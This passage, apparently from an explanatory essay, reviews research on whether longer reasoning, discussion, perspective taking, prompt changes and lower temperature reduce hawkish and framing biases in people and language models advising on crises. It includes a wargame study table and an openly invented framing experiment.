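The evidence on whether longer thinking makes people less hawkish is mixed. In the computer game that Kahneman and Renshon cite, spending time imagining other players' motives made people more suspicious. But in *Shooting from the Hip*, Rathbun, Pomeroy and Kertzer found that intuition favours retaliation, while careful analysis tends to favour diplomacy. Their evidence includes an experiment with time pressure and a study of texts by American Cold War officials. The two findings may be compatible, because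 guessing at hidden motives differs from comparing the consequences of several options.

*The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) tested whether longer reasoning reduces bias in models. It compared reasoning models with similar models that answered directly, using 30 business scenarios that covered six biases. Each scenario was given with and without a detail that shouldn't affect the choice. Reasoning models were no less biased in any of the four model families. Their bias was 0.031 higher on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.157).

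Letting models reason for longer didn't reliably reduce bias either, partly because they often didn't use the extra tokens (pieces of text). Claude Haiku 4.5 could use up to 8,192 tokens but averaged 620, and GPT-5.1 used about 118 however high the limit was. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about the effect of much longer reasoning. Users also can't assume that raising the limit makes a model reason for longer.

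Other tests suggest that reasoning helps most when a problem has an answer to work out, as in the lotteries but not in Payne's earlier crises. In *More or Less Wrong* (2025), models compared quantities after reading prompts that stressed words such as "more" or "less". Explicit reasoning greatly reduced the influence of these words but did not remove it. But in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), step-by-step reasoning strengthened the preference for an option because of its position in three small models and reversed it in a fourth.

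Reasoning can also supply arguments for a hawkish choice. Payne suggests that the models in the nuclear tournament may have refused even symbolic concessions because they treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation. More time to develop that argument wouldn't necessarily make them more likely to compromise.

### Talking it over

Discussion did not significantly reduce the three biases in human groups. In Zhu and colleagues' simulated groups, the loss frame still increased gambling, although deaths no longer raised suspicion in groups of equals. In *Diplomacy by Committee* (2025), Wayne, Mukaigawara, Kertzer and Holmes found that groups of people initially judged an adversary to be more determined than individuals did, and then revised that judgment less when they received new information.

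Talking to the adversary looks more promising. In Chupilkin's security dilemma game, 65% of games between models ended in conflict when the players couldn't communicate, compared with 42.5% when they could. The messages may have reduced conflict by supplying missing information rather than by correcting a bias.

### Considering the adversary's view

*Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma* (Kertzer, Brutger and Quek, 2024) reports an experiment in China and the United States in which seeing a crisis through an adversary's eyes often led people towards escalation rather than cooperation. *Perceiving a Competitor* (Abbe, 2026), a monograph from the US Army War College, warns that this apparent remedy for misreading an adversary's motives can make matters worse when people already feel threatened. Someone who imagines a hostile enemy planning its next move may become more frightened.

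Abbe recommends that leaders look for information about the adversary's view instead of imagining it. Abbe also recommends slowing decisions down and using premortems, in which planners suppose that their plan has failed and explain why.

No published study seems to have tested directly whether taking an adversary's perspective makes models less hawkish. The closest evidence comes from *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025). It reused the 14-day game designed by Rivera and colleagues, in which one model plays all eight nations, but kept only the scenario with no initial conflict. It also replaced the original models with Mistral 7B, a small open model with little safety training. Each version was run ten times and scored as in the original study.

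Elbaum and Panter changed either the temperature (the randomness of the answers) or the prompt. One addition to the prompt summarized research on escalation, including reminders that adversaries may feel threatened or misinterpret a move. Another asked the model to write private thoughts on how to pursue its objectives while avoiding unwanted reactions from adversaries. A third asked for private thoughts on de-escalation. Each addition was under 50 words, compared with about 1,800 in the original prompt.

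| Change | Average escalation score per nation | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1) | 6.37 | – |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Summary of research on escalation | about 5.9 | 8% |
| Thoughts on objectives and adversaries' reactions | 4.61 | 28% |
| Thoughts on de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

The model still escalated over the 14 days, but more slowly. On the last day, the average score was 11.1 without any change, 6.7 at the lowest temperature and 6.5 with the de-escalation prompt. Those two changes also reduced non-nuclear violent actions by more than 80%. With the de-escalation prompt, nuclear actions fell to none from 0.08 per nation in each game, or about six across all ten games.

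The prompt that named de-escalation as the subject had the largest effect, and the reminders about how adversaries see things had the smallest, so the model may simply have followed a hint about what the user wanted. Elbaum and Panter did not measure whether it judged its adversaries more accurately. They also did not measure whether the calmer nations achieved their objectives, so some of the restraint could have been a failure to respond when needed.

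Lower temperature works differently. It makes a model's likeliest choices even more likely, so it reduces violence only if the likeliest choices are already peaceful. In simplified form, a model at temperature T gives each option a weight of p^(1/T), where p is the option's probability at temperature 1. If a model holds back 70% of the time and attacks 30% of the time at temperature 1, then at temperature 0.5 it holds back more often:

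0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²) = 0.49 / 0.58 ≈ 0.84

If the model attacks 70% of the time at temperature 1, the same change raises its attacks to 84%.

Elbaum and Panter chose Mistral as a hard test because they expected it to escalate more than the original models. But if the scores in the two studies are comparable, Mistral escalated less than GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 did from the same starting situation. Their study tested only one model, with ten games per version, so the exact reductions may not carry over to other models.

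They conclude that calls to restrict the use of language models in national security are premature, because simple changes can control escalation. The same result can also support caution, because if fewer than 50 words can cut escalation by more than half, a careless sentence in a ministry's prompt might increase it just as much.

### Restating the choice in the opposite frame

Another possible remedy is to describe a choice in terms of both gains and losses before deciding. No published study seems to have tested this in crisis decisions, for either people or models. Even so, it is easy to ask a model both ways and see whether the wording affects its advice.

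Suppose states A and B dispute ten border villages, and A's foreign ministry asks a model whether to send troops. It asks three versions of the question 100 times each, always in a new conversation. The counts are invented.

| Version of the question | Runs that recommend troops (invented) |
|---|---|
| Loss terms: without troops, A will lose exactly four of its ten villages | 58 |
| Gain terms: without troops, A will save exactly six of its ten villages | 40 |
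| Gain terms, with the names A and B exchanged throughout | 25 |

The first two versions describe the same outcome, because "exactly" rules out reading "four" as "at least four". The difference of 18 runs is therefore a framing effect in the same direction as in humans. With 100 runs per version, chance alone would rarely produce a difference of more than about 14.

In the last version, the model advises B, which is now in exactly the position A was in before, so the difference of 15 runs must come from the names or from chance. Chance would rarely produce a difference of more than about 13. If A and B are real countries, the model may have learned something relevant about them, such as how often each has broken agreements. As with the peace plans, repeating the question with invented names would show whether the difference comes from the countries' reputations.

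The ministry could then put both descriptions in a single prompt and see what the model recommends. If the model's recommendations are the same across versions, they no longer depend on the wording, but they could still be wrong. For example, a model could recommend troops 40 times in every version when an uninvolved observer might think troops were clearly necessary or clearly reckless.

### Correcting a bias the model doesn't have

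A correction designed for people can make a model worse if the model doesn't share their bias. In Kraishan's scenarios, all seven models showed a framing effect opposite to the human one. Suppose such a model recommends sending troops in 40 runs when outcomes are described as losses and in 58 when they are described as gains. An instruction not to gamble to avoid a loss might cut the 40 to 25 and leave the 58 unchanged, which would increase the framing effect from 18 runs to 33.

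The reversal needs more testing because it is based on five framing scenarios and conflicts with earlier results from the same benchmark and with the effects found in GPT-4o and in Payne's crises. Kraishan could not determine why. Loss aversion also tended in the opposite direction to the human bias in every model, but the five scenarios varied too much to establish a general reversal. Until researchers understand these differences, a ministry should measure the bias in the model it uses, on problems like its own.

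Correcting for too much suspicion is more dangerous, because it can hide a real threat. In the earlier example of a neighbour that mobilises its army, the correct probability that it was hostile was 36%, but a leader who overlooked its fear arrived at 77%. Bringing that leader back to 36% means dividing the odds of hostility by six. Applying the same correction to a model that already says 36% gives

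odds: (0.36 / 0.64) / 6 ≈ 0.094

probability: 0.094 / 1.094 ≈ 0.09

The model's estimate of the chance of hostility would now be 9%. A government that raises its alert at 20% would have done so on the original estimate but not on the corrected one.

This concern is realistic because some models already attribute less hostility to people than human judges do, and the simulated advisers in the sinking task tended not to infer an attack. Elbaum and Panter say that not all escalation is undesirable. A fair test of their de-escalation prompt would include crises in which the adversary is about to attack, and count missed attacks as well as needless escalations.
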